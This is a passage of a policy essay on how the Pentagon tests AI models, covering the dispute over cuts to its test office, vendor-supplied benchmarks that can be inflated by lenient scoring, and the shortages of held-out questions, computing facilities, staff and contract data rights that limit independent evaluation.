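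Schmidt and Guertin (2025), the last two directors of the operational test office before the cut, argue in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* that fewer tests do not mean faster adoption, because commanders hesitate to use a system when they do not know its limits. Commanders can learn from a good test report what worked, what failed and where to be careful. Schmidt and Guertin accept that testing has to become faster, with more automation and simulation, but they object to removing experienced testers before automated tools can replace them.

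Schmidt and Guertin have an obvious interest in defending their former office, and their article relies more on experience than data. Some evidence supports their claim that poor testing slows adoption. Special operators in Somalia, for example, disconnected an early version of Maven because they found it useless. But some staff reportedly trusted Maven to catch outdated intelligence before the Minab strike, which suggests the opposite danger. In wartime, poor testing may not slow adoption, and troops may rely on a system whose limits nobody has explained. This risk, which Schmidt and Guertin also acknowledge, is a stronger reason for independent testing than slow adoption.

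The two sides are closer on timing. GAO argues that testers often get blamed for problems that began with unrealistic plans, because those problems first become visible in late tests. It wants testers involved from the start, with repeated small tests instead of a single large test at the end. This could save time, but a tester who has spent three years helping shape a system may come to feel responsible for its success. The test office could keep this from affecting the final judgement by assigning it to different people, using data the earlier team has not seen.

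### When the vendor supplies the score

Schmidt and Guertin's old office was designed for weapons that change slowly, but a company can replace a language model within weeks. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon relies on benchmarks provided by vendors, which the publication calls "rent-a-bench". It also reports that the June 2026 memorandum on national-security AI did not specify which office should provide assurance, and that no Pentagon office can independently evaluate these models at the scale required.

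A vendor's benchmark can be accurate and still mislead, because the vendor chooses the questions, the settings and the scoring method. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each task in one try. If the vendor counts a task as solved when any of three independent tries succeeds, the score is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. An officer who asks once will get a correct answer only 60% of the time, and asking three times will raise that to 94% only if she can tell which answer is right.

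To check such a score, a government needs questions that the vendor has not seen. These are hard to keep secret when the model runs on the vendor's computers, because each test sends the questions there. Testers can use new questions each time, but the supply will run out. If they have 1,000 questions and use 100 on each new version of a model that changes every six weeks, the supply will last 60 weeks. A test of 100 questions is also imprecise, since a score of 80% could be off by about eight points either way. Running the model on government computers would let testers reuse their questions more safely.

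Test teams need to arrange computing power before a new model is released. The target for fielding new models is 30 days, but War on the Rocks reports that accrediting a Pentagon-owned computing facility takes six to 18 months, and more than two years for classified or complex systems.

A shortage of staff may limit testing more than anything else. In May 2026 the Pentagon went from one approved supplier of leading models on its most secret networks to eight. If each supplier updates its model every six weeks, testers face about 69 new versions a year. Marking 1,140 answers from each version to check whether serious errors have doubled takes about 19 hours. One person could do this in a year for a single use of the models, but 20 uses would take about 15 people working full time, without any of them writing questions, running exercises or investigating failures. The Responsible AI Division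 had three people for all its work.

Hiring will take time because a new engineer may wait most of a year for a security clearance. The Pentagon has also been slow to count the AI specialists it already has. GAO recommended a timeline for defining and identifying this workforce, and that recommendation was still open in September 2025. The June memorandum calls for a reserve of outside technical experts, who could help sooner. But many people with the right skills work for the companies that make the models, so the government would have to keep them away from their employers' and competitors' products.

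Testers also need contracts that give them the model's raw outputs, a version that stays fixed during the test, and permission to share the results with other agencies. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon often cannot use data from its own operations to train AI because its contracts do not secure the right. Buyers have had advice on this for years. Airforce Technology's *US DoD must have guidance for AI acquisition process* describes material from Tradewind, the Pentagon's AI marketplace, advising them to consider data rights during negotiations. Having eight suppliers adds to the testers' work, but it should help the Pentagon secure these rights, because a company that refuses to allow testing can lose the business to one that agrees.

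A government that cannot repeat every test can still check a random sample of the vendor's results. If the vendor has marked one answer in ten wrongly, an expert who re-marks 29 randomly chosen answers has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. If the contract gives the expert access to the answers, this takes about half an hour at a minute per answer. The check would show whether the vendor marked its test honestly, but not whether the test was relevant to the model's intended job.
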